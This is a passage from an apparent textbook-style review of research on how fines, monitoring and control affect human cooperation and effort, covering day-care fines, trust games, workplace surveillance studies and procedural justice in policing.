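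By contrast, Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found fewer late pick-ups after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. They estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, or by about 40 percent. The 2012 estimate is rough because usable records survived for only 11 centres. In those centres, late pick-ups from January to May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, although they rose in three of them. The study had no comparison group without a fine.

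The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. It ranged from 1 to 10 euros per quarter of an hour, depending on family income. Two parents with two children, each working full-time at the minimum wage, would pay 12 euros for an hour's delay, more than either of them earned in that time. Parents helped to design the scheme over a year of meetings, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff. The town could also exclude the children of persistent offenders, so parents couldn't conclude that a fine was the worst that might happen. Any of these features could explain the result. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation based on self-interest, and the consultation fits the explanation based on duty equally well.

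### When a partner threatens a fine

In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Rockenbach tested whether a threat changes how people treat the person who makes it. They paired students in Bonn for a single anonymous game, with one as the principal and the other as the agent. Each started with 10 units. The principal could send the agent any number of her units, and the experimenters tripled the amount she sent. She also stated how much she wanted back, and he decided how much to return. If she sent all 10 and he returned 20, both ended up with 20.

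In one version, she could also threaten to have 4 units deducted from his earnings if he returned less than she had asked for. She didn't receive the deducted units. A selfish agent would return nothing without the threat and at most 4 units with it, so standard theory implies that she should always make the threat.

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran a similar game in Costa Rica with 126 students and 76 chief executives of coffee mills. Each unit of game money was worth ten times as many dollars for executives as for students, and the executives earned about $65 on average. The table shows the percentage of the tripled amount that agents returned.

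| Group | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Bonn | 40.6 | 30.3 | 47.6 |
| Students in Costa Rica | 31.6 | 34.9 | 52.9 |
| Chief executives | 44.1 | 32.7 | 61.4 |

All three groups returned the most to principals who could have threatened a fine but chose not to. In Bonn, these principals earned 13.8 units on average, compared with 9.2 for those who threatened a fine and 11.3 where no fine was available. Part of the gap arose because the principals who made no threat also sent more money. The only other thing the agents knew about them was how much they wanted back. After allowing for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach found that a threat reduced the return by 4.6 units.

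It is less certain that the threat did harm compared with having no fine at all. The Costa Rican students returned slightly more under the threat than when no fine was available. Executives returned less, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. As in the Massachusetts experiment by Burdin and colleagues, much of the apparent harm from control may be the absence of a reward that people give for restraint.

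In Bonn, the damage from threatening a fine depended on how much the principal asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount would give both players equal earnings. If she asked for that or less, the threat lowered the return from 43 to 35 percent of the tripled amount, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If she asked for more, it lowered the return from 60 to 22 percent. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that agents resented the use of a threat to enforce an unfair division. But the fine was only 4 units, so some agents may simply have chosen to pay it rather than meet a large demand. At least half of those who incurred the fine returned nothing.

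Two-thirds of the principals in Bonn made the threat. In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach first showed another 50 principals how agents had responded, and 34 still made the threat. The researchers infer that people want to punish cheats even when this costs them money. In Costa Rica, 61 percent of executives and 79 percent of students made the threat.

In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, a field study of nearly 3,000 households, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little support for the harmful effects reported in laboratory experiments.

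### Why punishment can sustain cooperation

Punishment often works well in groups. In a public-goods game, each member decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose four people play and each unit in the pot pays 0.4 units to every member. Contributing one unit earns the group 1.6 units but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish member contributes nothing. Without punishment, contributions usually start fairly high, then decline as free-riders discourage cooperative members.

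In the experiments in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), group members could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. People paid to punish free-riders, and this sustained cooperation.

These punishers were contributors themselves, punishing people who exploited the whole group. In the Bonn game, the principal threatened someone who might fall short of a target she had set for her own benefit. Fehr and Rockenbach argue that the moral legitimacy of the punishment explains the difference. Their results for fair and greedy demands support this, but the games also differ in other ways. Punishment in the group game follows an offence, while the Bonn principal made her threat before the agent had done anything wrong. Group punishment also reassures people who are willing to contribute as long as others do.

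An employer who adds incentives may weaken this kind of enforcement among colleagues. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, gave contributors in a public-goods game a private reward. Other members then punished free-riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the reward.

### How incentives and social motives combine

A 2012 review by the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes classified such cases by whether an incentive strengthens social motives or weakens them. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, summarises three ways in which it can weaken them:

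- **Bad news.** The incentive reveals something about the person who imposes it, or what she believes about others, as in Sliwka's model of trust.
- **Moral disengagement.** It makes the decision look like one in which ethics doesn't matter, as when a duty becomes a purchase.
- **Loss of autonomy.** It makes people feel pressured, as in cognitive evaluation theory.

Incentives can also strengthen voluntary cooperation. Punishing free-riders may assure others that their contributions won't go to waste, and a charge can draw attention to a moral reason for acting. Schmelz and Bowles (2026) report in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* that Ireland's small tax on plastic bags in 2002 almost eliminated their use, apparently because it reminded shoppers of their environmental values.

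Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish the damage that any incentive does, however small, from damage that grows with its size. In a simple version, let d be the extra cooperation that each euro of a fine produces through deterrence, n the voluntary cooperation that each euro destroys, and k the amount lost just because a fine exists. A fine of f euros then changes cooperation by:

(d − n)f − k

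If d is greater than n, a fine increases cooperation only when it exceeds k / (d − n). With d = 2, n = 1 and k = 5, a fine of 3 euros reduces cooperation and one of 10 euros increases it. If n is at least as large as d, no fine increases cooperation.

Gneezy and Rustichini report what looks like a case of fixed damage. Students paid 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than students who heard nothing about payment for answers. The researchers also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness in Haifa.

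### Enforced and voluntary public policy

Schmelz surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 about five measures against COVID-19. She asked how far they would agree to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Answers ran from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully).

Enforcement reduced agreement most for using a contact-tracing app. About 51 percent chose one of the top two answers if the app was voluntary, compared with 29 percent if it was compulsory. Depending on the measure, 25 to 40 percent of people agreed less under enforcement, while 12 to 28 percent agreed more. For masks and travel limits, the increases and decreases cancelled out. People who distrusted the government reacted more negatively to enforcement, as did people who trusted their fellow citizens. Older people from the former East Germany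 minded enforcement less than older West Germans did for every measure except masks.

In April 2022, Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans similar questions about climate policy, and asked roughly 60 percent of them about COVID-19 policy as well. For a 21°C limit in living rooms, 63 percent chose one of the top two levels of agreement if the limit was voluntary, compared with 25 percent if it was enforced. Across five policies in each area, the average drop in agreement under enforcement was 52 percent larger for climate than for COVID-19.

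People who believed a policy was effective usually minded enforcement less, except for limits on meat and room temperature. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement even raised agreement. These are correlations, though, and people who dislike a ban may persuade themselves that it is useless. Two attempts to change people's reactions had almost no effect: telling them that the rules would catch free-riders, and presenting a smaller carbon footprint as a shared moral duty.

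Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that "people don't feel like they are being controlled by a higher price". A carbon tax may therefore protect people's sense of autonomy better than a ban. But a low price, such as the day-care fine, may leave people feeling entitled to the behaviour they pay for.

Schmelz and Bowles don't reject mandates. In their model, electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them. Buyers weigh the extra cost against the value they place on protecting the climate. A city ban on conventional cars lowers that value for some people but also makes conventional cars less useful. If the second effect gets enough people to switch, electric cars become cheap enough to keep spreading after the ban ends. If the ban weakens people's values too much, the change lasts only as long as the ban.

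### Whether stated opposition predicts behaviour

The survey answers seem to predict some voluntary behaviour. Germany launched its voluntary tracing app in June 2020, and within six weeks people had installed it on about 37 percent of compatible phones. In Schmelz's survey, 36 percent of respondents had fully agreed to use it voluntarily. The two figures match only if the strongest answer alone is counted. Including the next strongest would have predicted 51 percent. Schmelz and Bowles report that agreement in earlier waves of the survey also predicted voluntary vaccination.

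None of this tests the answers about enforcement, because people were free to refuse the app. The questions also asked whether people were comfortable doing what a policy required, not whether they would obey it. Schmelz cites another German survey in which the vast majority said they would comply with compulsory masks. Someone can strongly dislike a rule and still follow it, especially if breaking it is expensive. Answers with no money at stake may also exaggerate how much control reduces cooperation, as in the unpaid version of Falk and Kosfeld's game.

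The opposition may matter more where the government can't easily check what people do, such as how warm they keep their living rooms. It could also lead people to vote against a policy. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that anger at pandemic mandates spread to health professionals, governments and science in general, but their survey doesn't measure whether the mandates caused this. A stronger test would introduce the same rule as a recommendation in some randomly chosen towns and as an enforced requirement in others, then compare compliance and later voluntary cooperation.

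## Monitoring in real workplaces

Employers are often better placed than governments to learn how people react to control, because they have records of what their staff did before the checks began. Researchers have used such records, and jobs they designed themselves, to study monitoring in the field. Monitoring clearly helped the employer in several of these studies.

### Less cheating and theft

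Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment in telephone call centres, reported in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. Some employees were reporting donations that nobody had promised, and the researchers varied how closely the employer checked these reports. A significant share of employees behaved like "rational cheaters", who cheat when the gain exceeds the likely loss. But many did not respond to changes in monitoring, and this was related to how well they thought the employer treated them. Checking these employees brought the employer little benefit, though it doesn't seem to have done much harm either.

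Restaurant servers can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and cancelling the sale in the computer. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect this kind of theft. Each week, the software gave managers a list of the most blatant cases and the employees responsible. The supplier's team installed it area by area, on a schedule apparently unrelated to how much theft a restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

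Detected theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 per restaurant a week. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by about 10.5 percent. The extra revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Some of it may have come from a drop in theft that the software could not prove, since it reported only cases that a server could not explain away. Servers may also have worked harder at selling, because those who could no longer steal could make up the loss in tips by selling more drinks and giving better service.

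Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave afterwards, but most of the improvement came from existing staff who changed their behaviour. The published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), also considers whether a sense of fairness or a general feeling of closer oversight made servers more productive.

Monitoring can also let an employer offer better terms. In a field experiment in Nairobi, researchers put tracking devices in minibuses and gave some owners, chosen at random, access to the data. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* reports that these owners reduced the payment they demanded from their drivers, and that the drivers worked longer hours and drove in ways that did less damage to the vehicle. The World Bank's Development Impact blog puts the increase in profits at 13 percent, or about $600 over six months, for a device that cost $125. The drivers also benefited, which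 may have made the tracking easier to accept.

### The parts of a job that nobody watches

In the restaurants, effort probably moved from theft to sales, which suited the employer. But effort can also move away from work the employer values. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 in what became known as the multitask model. A worker divides his effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If she rewards or penalises only the tasks she can measure, an hour spent on them becomes more valuable to him, so he spends less time on the others.

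Suppose the insurance clerk spends 20 hours a week checking files and 20 helping claimants by phone. In each task, the first 20 hours are worth 40 euros an hour to the company, and any further hours are worth 10 euros an hour. When his manager starts monitoring the files, the clerk moves ten hours from the phone to the files.

| | Hours on files | Hours on calls | Value of files | Value of calls | Total value |
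|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 20 | 20 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Files monitored | 30 | 10 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |

The manager sees the value of the files rise by 100 euros but doesn't see the 400 euros she has lost on the calls. This loss is not crowding out, because the clerk hasn't taken offence and works as many hours as before. It occurs only if the tasks compete for the same effort. If careful checking prevented confused phone calls, monitoring the files could improve both. When an important task is hard to measure, the model implies that the principal may do better with weak incentives even for the tasks she can measure well.

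Workers may neglect the parts of a job their employer doesn't check because they resent being monitored, or because they are shifting effort to the parts that are checked. Such shifting should increase with the size of the penalty, while workers who object to distrust might react just as badly to a small one. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, designed a job that could help to distinguish these explanations.

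Researchers offered 91 students 20 euros each to take home 780 euro coins and identify their value and country of origin. Each student chose a time to return the coins the next day. One group worked without checks. The researchers told the other two groups to expect a check of one of the four boxes. In one of these groups, more than ten mistakes in that box cost the student 1 euro. In the other, more than two mistakes cost 15 euros.

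| | No checks | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Reported working time in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late. Displacement can't easily explain this, because those who faced the small penalty were no more accurate than students without checks and worked no longer. Belot and Schröder conclude that the students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late, which wasted the researchers' time but carried no penalty, whereas careless work could cost them money and theft was a crime.

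Students in the monitored groups had to come back on another day to collect the rest of their pay. That was equally annoying whether the remaining sum was 1 euro or 15, so it could also explain why they were late about equally often.

The evidence that the large penalty improved accuracy is weaker than it looks. The average number of mistakes fell by about a third (Belot and Schröder report 40 percent), but it varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 16 in the group without checks and 11 in the group with the large penalty. With about 30 students in each group, a difference of 3.3 mistakes between the averages could easily be due to chance. Belot and Schröder's statistical model assumes much less variation.

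Monitoring doesn't always make people neglect the rest of their work. In a field experiment in Kenya, *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* found that making monitoring more visible improved remote workers' performance on parts of the job that did not directly affect their pay. The employer changed neither the contracts nor the monitoring technology.

### Truck drivers in Liberia

Managers of Liberian trucking companies can choose which drivers to monitor, and they seem to choose well. Rain and dirt roads make journey times so unpredictable that a driver can take long breaks or carry unauthorised passengers without raising suspicion. For *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau (2017) offered 62 companies free GPS trackers for randomly selected trucks.

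Tracked drivers' average speed was 58 percent higher, partly because they took shorter breaks, and they did not have more accidents or higher maintenance costs. The speeds come from interviews because trucks without trackers produced no GPS data. Managers had reason to exaggerate the benefit and drivers to play it down, but their accounts gave similar results.

By the end of the study, managers had put the device on only 80 of the 123 selected trucks, although standard theory implies that they should have put a free device with such benefits on every truck. Managers tended to choose drivers who had been slower, had broken more rules and had got on less well with them. The 58 percent gain therefore applies mainly to drivers with plenty of room to improve, and we shouldn't expect it across a whole fleet.

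De Rochambeau explains the managers' choices with a model adapted from later work by Bénabou and Tirole. In the signalling models discussed earlier, control reveals something about the principal or what she knows. Here, the driver wants to reveal something about himself. If he works hard when nobody can check, his manager can see that he cares about the job. Once the truck has a tracker, he may be working hard only to stay out of trouble, so his effort is weaker evidence of his motivation. Average effort in the model is:

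(a + bm) / k + μ / (1 + rm²)

The amount of monitoring is m, and k measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome. Drivers' average intrinsic motivation is a, and their average response to the incentives that monitoring creates is b. The symbol μ measures how much a driver cares what his manager thinks of his motivation, and r compares how much drivers differ in their response to incentives with how much they differ in intrinsic motivation.

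More monitoring increases the first part of the formula and reduces the second. Suppose b, k and r all equal 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 1.5 then adds 1 to effort through incentives but subtracts about 0.49μ, because hard work now improves the driver's reputation less. The extra monitoring therefore reduces effort if μ is greater than about 2.

The results for individual drivers partly support this. Those who had performed well before the experiment gained little or no speed. De Rochambeau also looked at the third of drivers whose characteristics made managers least likely to track them. According to their managers, these drivers followed the rules less and took worse care of their trucks once they had a tracker. The drivers themselves liked working for the firm less.

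A manager who can track a truck will discover more rule-breaking, so his rating of the driver could fall even if the driver's behavior hasn't changed. That wouldn't explain why the drivers liked the firm less, though. Since managers seldom tracked their best drivers, the estimates for them probably rest on few cases. But if managers elsewhere also avoid monitoring their best people, workplace data will mostly show monitoring where it does the most good.

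### A limit designed to be easy to evade

Herz and Zihlmann tried to measure the cost of control by removing as much of its benefit as they could. They hired 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short jobs, without telling them they were in a study. Each worker looked at 20 pictures of lacrosse matches and extracted five pieces of information from every readable picture. The job paid $1 regardless of quality, so a worker could earn the money by marking every picture as unreadable.

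Everyone then received a second set of 20 pictures. For about half the workers, chosen at random, nothing changed. The others learned that they would lose the $1 if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. Only two of the 20 were unreadable. The limit was easy to evade, because a worker could mark a picture as readable and type anything. Herz and Zihlmann therefore expected no disciplining effect, and their results show the harm from control without most of the gains that an effective rule would bring.

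They counted a worker's output as:

output = 20 − readable pictures skipped − pictures transcribed wrongly

Without the limit, workers got 0.8 fewer pictures right in the second set than in the first, compared with 1.5 fewer with the limit. The difference of 0.7 pictures is a 5.5 percent loss of output.

The limit slightly reduced the number of readable pictures that workers skipped, but they made 16.8 percent more transcription errors than they would have without it. Replacing a skipped picture with a wrong answer leaves output unchanged, so workers must also have made mistakes on pictures they would otherwise have got right. An employer who monitored only skipped pictures would have concluded that the limit was working.

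The loss came mainly from people who had worked carefully without being forced to. Herz and Zihlmann divided workers by how long they had spent on the first set. Output fell by 8.7 percent among the slower half, whom they considered more motivated, and did not change significantly among the rest. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, since some people are simply slow, but workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set also showed a larger loss than those who had not (9.6 percent compared with 4.2 percent).

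Output also fell more on harder pictures, by 20.5 percent on the hardest third and 8.3 percent on the middle third, with no significant change on the easiest third. The 20.5 percent drop was only about a quarter of a picture per worker, because people got few of the hardest ones right to begin with. The absolute loss on the middle third was slightly larger. Whether the loss on hard work matters more therefore depends on what that work is worth. An insurance company might lose little if its clerks became less careful with routine claims, but a great deal if they missed an elaborate fraud.

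Despite the hidden costs of control, Herz and Zihlmann expect moderately effective controls to improve performance overall, particularly where good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. They introduced the limit into an existing working relationship, so people who join a firm that already has such a limit may mind it less. In the field experiment by Landry and colleagues, workers returned kindness, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did.

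### Electronic monitoring across many jobs

Studies of electronic monitoring cover a wider range of work, though many can't show cause and effect. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines results from 70 independent samples. It expresses each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if there is no linear relationship.

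| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

"Counterproductive behaviour" includes wasting time online and mistreating colleagues. All the correlations are small. A correlation of 0.11, for example, means monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, meta-analyses by Ravid and colleagues in 2023 and König in 2025 also found no consistent improvement in performance, but more stress.

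Although the average correlation is near zero, Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so monitoring probably helps performance a little in some workplaces and hurts it a little in others. They also left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals because it is a single, well-defined behaviour. According to the multitask model, monitoring should work best in such cases.

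Field studies found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress, while laboratory studies found none. That isn't surprising, since students in one laboratory experiment put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and had no job to worry about. But only three of the field studies were experiments. Most of the others compared monitored and unmonitored employees, who may have differed in other ways. For example, call centres monitor their staff heavily and might be stressful anyway. Companies with a lot of misconduct also have more reason to monitor people, which could explain the link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour.

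The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. These results are hard to reconcile with Raveendhran and Fast's suggestion that feedback makes tracking easier to accept. Employees in these studies may have experienced the feedback more as pressure than as help, but the averages can't show whether they did.

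More field experiments would help, but only if some participants work without monitoring. In a trial in Addis Ababa, Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) tested financial and behavioural incentives for safer driving, and put GPS devices in all the minibuses, including those in the control group. This design can show what the incentives add to monitoring, but not what monitoring does by itself.

### When an algorithm decides

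In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment, control raised performance only when it came from a person. The estimates below pool all five rounds and show how many more sliders each group of agents placed than agents whom a human principal had left free. Agents placed about 28 sliders on average.

| Who decided | Agent left free | Agent controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Human principal | 0 | +2.4 |
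| Algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Controlled agents did equally well whether a person or an algorithm controlled them. The contrast arises because agents did worse when a person had left them free than when an algorithm had. If agents had rewarded a person's restraint, as they seemed to in Burdin and colleagues' experiment, they should have done better when a person left them free.

Part of the reason may be that considerate principals spared agents who were struggling and would have placed fewer sliders anyway. The algorithm chose at random, so its decisions could not depend on how well an agent was doing. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's pre-planned test found no effect of control in the first round, when principals had no earlier rounds to learn from.

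Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite a 2025 laboratory experiment by Strobel, in which employees chose more effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. People may try harder to meet a standard set by another person, although Strobel's subjects only stated how much effort they would make.

Agents in the slider experiment trusted a human principal less after she had controlled them, and they saw human control more negatively than control by the algorithm. Employers may still face resentment if they leave such decisions to software, because the principals in this experiment could not choose or influence the algorithm, so agents had no reason to blame them for it. In a company, staff know that a manager decided to buy the software and set its limits, so they may blame her for the control.

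## Fair procedure and legitimacy as conditions for willing compliance

People sometimes accept a restriction from one person that they would resent from another. The insurance manager could announce her five compulsory checks by e-mail, or she could ask her clerks where claims go wrong, explain why she chose five, and do the same checks on the claims she handles herself. The clerks lose the same freedom either way, but they may react differently. Their reaction may depend largely on whether they think she has the right to make and enforce the rule, a belief that researchers call legitimacy. It may also depend on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how she reaches and applies her decision, whatever its outcome. Most of the evidence on both comes from policing.

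### Tyler's theory of why people obey

In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (1990) contrasts an instrumental view of obedience with a normative one. On the instrumental view, people weigh what they gain by breaking a law against the chance and severity of punishment. On the normative view, they also obey because they think they should. They may think a particular law is just, or they may accept the authority's right to make it even if they disagree with it. During the Vietnam War, for example, some Americans fought despite their doubts because they accepted the government's right to decide, while others refused because they thought the war immoral.

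Legitimacy is especially useful to an authority because it gives people a reason to obey all of its rules, including those on which they have no moral opinion. It also saves money, because police and courts spend much less when people comply without surveillance than when officials have to threaten or use force.

According to Tyler, authorities earn legitimacy mainly by treating people fairly. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* describes four elements of a fair encounter:

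- **Voice:** people can tell their side of the story.
- **Neutrality:** the authority decides consistently and without bias.
- **Respect:** it treats people politely and with dignity.
- **Trustworthy motives:** it is honest and open about its reasons.

Tyler gives the example of a driver in traffic court. If the judge listens, considers the driver's arguments and gives good reasons, the driver may leave with a favourable view of the court even though he has to pay the fine. Tyler thinks people care about being heard partly for its own sake, whereas an older theory held that they value a say only because it helps them get the result they want.

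### The Chicago study

For Tyler's study, interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly selected people in Chicago in spring 1984, and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked people what they thought of the police and courts, and how far they obeyed the law. In the first round, 652 people had recently dealt with the police or courts over something in which they had a personal stake. In the second, 291 had done so since their first interview, so Tyler could compare their views before and after the experience.

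In Tyler's research, people who saw the authorities as legitimate reported more compliance, and people who thought the authorities' procedures were fair were more likely to see them as legitimate. Neutrality, honesty, respect and a chance to speak mattered more to people than winning. Hamilton (1991) notes in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, that personal morality also strongly influenced compliance. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy partly because authorities can change it more easily than they can change personal morality.

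The study relied on what people told an interviewer about their own law-breaking. Someone who thinks everyone ought to obey the police may be less willing to admit disobeying them. Hamilton praises the repeated interviews but warns that Tyler's statistical models are "theories, not facts", because other models might fit the same data. The results about changes over time rest on the smallest samples, and she thinks they need replication most.

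Hamilton also doubts that fair procedure can make up for very bad outcomes. Revolutionary leaders usually complain about who gets what, and people without enough food may not be satisfied with the freedom to complain about it. Similarly, clerks are unlikely to feel much gratitude toward a manager who consults them politely and then gives them an impossible workload.

### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

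Tyler's theory is that fair treatment increases legitimacy, which increases compliance. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that researchers have mostly shown only that the three are correlated. They also doubt that a few encounters can change much, because views of the police build up over a lifetime under the influence of family, neighbourhood and history. Almost everyone already accepts laws against robbery and assault, so it is unclear why politer policing would persuade robbers to stop. Nagin and Telep still think the police should treat people fairly, because fair treatment has value whether or not it reduces crime.

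Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies covering 95 samples. Only a few studies followed the same people over time. The average correlations were:

| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
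| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Perceived fairness is closely related to legitimacy but has little relationship with compliance. In longitudinal studies, fairness did not predict compliance once Walters and Bolger controlled for legitimacy. This fits Tyler's idea that fairness affects compliance through legitimacy. But even if fairness increases legitimacy and legitimacy increases compliance, the estimated effect is small. Multiplying the estimates for these two steps (0.32 and 0.22) gives about 0.07, so people who felt one standard deviation more fairly treated would comply only 0.07 standard deviations more.

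The causation may also run the other way, from legitimacy to perceived fairness. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long records of delinquency. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate at 18 were more likely to feel fairly treated at 19, but feeling fairly treated at 18 did not predict seeing the authorities as legitimate at 19. People who already accept an authority may give it the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, a clerk may think his manager's new rule is fair because he likes her.

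More surveys of this kind won't settle the question. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) already combined 123 studies with about 201,000 participants. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* accepts that fairness and legitimacy are associated, but finds little evidence that deliberate attempts to make policing fairer will substantially improve cooperation. It adds that tactics that gain compliance also need moral and legal scrutiny. An authority could use courtesy to get people to accept a rule they have good reason to reject.

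### Trials with police officers

The Queensland Community Engagement Trial tested the theory at 60 roadside operations where police breath-tested drivers. Researchers randomly assigned each operation to run as usual or to use a script containing the four elements of fair treatment. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues report in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* that an ordinary stop took about 20 seconds and consisted of little more than instructions for using the breathalyser. With the script, officers also talked about topics such as deaths on the road.

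CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such programmes, reports that the script improved drivers' views of the police and of drinking and driving, as well as their satisfaction and compliance. The evidence came from questionnaires, though, so it doesn't show whether fewer people later drove drunk. The Inter-American Development Bank notes that nobody had surveyed the drivers' opinions before the stop. Random assignment partly makes up for this but can't guarantee that the two groups started out alike.

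Researchers then repeated the trial in Scotland as the Scottish Community Engagement Trial. Drivers' trust in the officers and satisfaction with their conduct fell relative to the comparison sites, and the police's legitimacy did not change. In later interviews, officers said they had been poorly informed about the trial's purpose and what they had to do. A script is itself a form of control, and officers who resent it may sound insincere when they read it out.

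The Scottish result doesn't refute Tyler's theory, because the theory concerns people who feel fairly treated and the script apparently didn't make drivers feel that way. Posch's doctoral thesis, which used data from this trial and several online experiments, still concluded that procedural justice plays a central role. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to produce legitimacy by giving staff a script.

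Telep, one of the two critics, also helped run a more intensive trial in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime street segments to officers who received 40 hours of training in fair treatment. The rest went to officers who received half a day of training on policing such places. Only 28 officers took part. Observers who didn't know which training an officer had received rode along on 129 shifts.

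The training changed how officers behaved. Trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on overall fairness than the other officers, were less often disrespectful, and made fewer arrests. During the nine months of the trial, recorded crime fell by 14 percent relative to the other streets, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force.

These results are good news for fair policing, but they don't confirm the theory. Residents did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, so greater legitimacy may not be what reduced crime. The surveys may have missed a small change, because trained officers supplied only about half of the policing on their streets, and the final Houston survey, done by telephone because of the pandemic, got only 109 responses. The trained officers were also told to build trust, while the other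 officers focused only on reducing crime, so either the training or the instruction could have made the difference.

A wider review, summarised in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, combined 40 evaluations of police interventions that included at least one element of fair treatment. The odds that people reported complying and cooperating were 1.62 times as high with the intervention as without it. The figure for legitimacy was similar (1.58), but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. The evidence for a gain in legitimacy is therefore weak, but it doesn't rule one out.

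According to *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), researchers increasingly use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before giving their opinion of the police. Vignettes make it easy to vary one element of fairness at a time. But people who say they would obey a polite officer may behave differently when obeying means giving something up.

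### Explaining a pay cut

The psychologist Jerald Greenberg found a similar role for fair treatment at work. In a 1990 study, he followed three plants of a manufacturing company that had lost some large contracts. Two plants cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks, and the third left it unchanged. At one of the two, the company's president explained the reasons for the cut in detail, expressed regret and answered questions at length. At the other, employees heard about the cut in a short meeting with little explanation.

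Theft rose at both plants while pay was lower, but it rose much more where the explanation was poor. When pay returned to normal, so did theft. Employees who had heard the full explanation also felt less underpaid, although they had lost just as much money.

Greenberg measured theft by the value of stock the company couldn't account for, which is more convincing than asking people whether they steal. The study's main weakness is that it tested each kind of explanation at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could have affected the result. The president also gave the first group more information and more sympathy, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. A pay cut, like a new rule, is an unwelcome decision that staff have to live with, although it isn't a form of control. For the insurance manager, an hour spent explaining why she wants five checks might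 be a small loss compared with the goodwill she could lose.

### Restrictions with a good reason

Laboratory experiments have tested legitimacy more directly, by changing the reason for a minimum or the way people agree to it. Schnedler and Vadovic, in the 2011 version of *Legitimacy of Control*, assume that an agent feels guilty if he gives less than he thinks the principal expects. A principal who imposes a low minimum seems to expect little of him, so he can give little without feeling guilty. But if she has another good reason for the minimum, it reveals less about what she expects.

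The hidden costs of control were lower when a rule was not aimed at one particular agent, and also when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. People seem to distinguish between a rule that stops them from taking someone's property and one that forces them to be generous. A clerk might therefore object less to a lock on the petty cash than to a required minimum number of checks.

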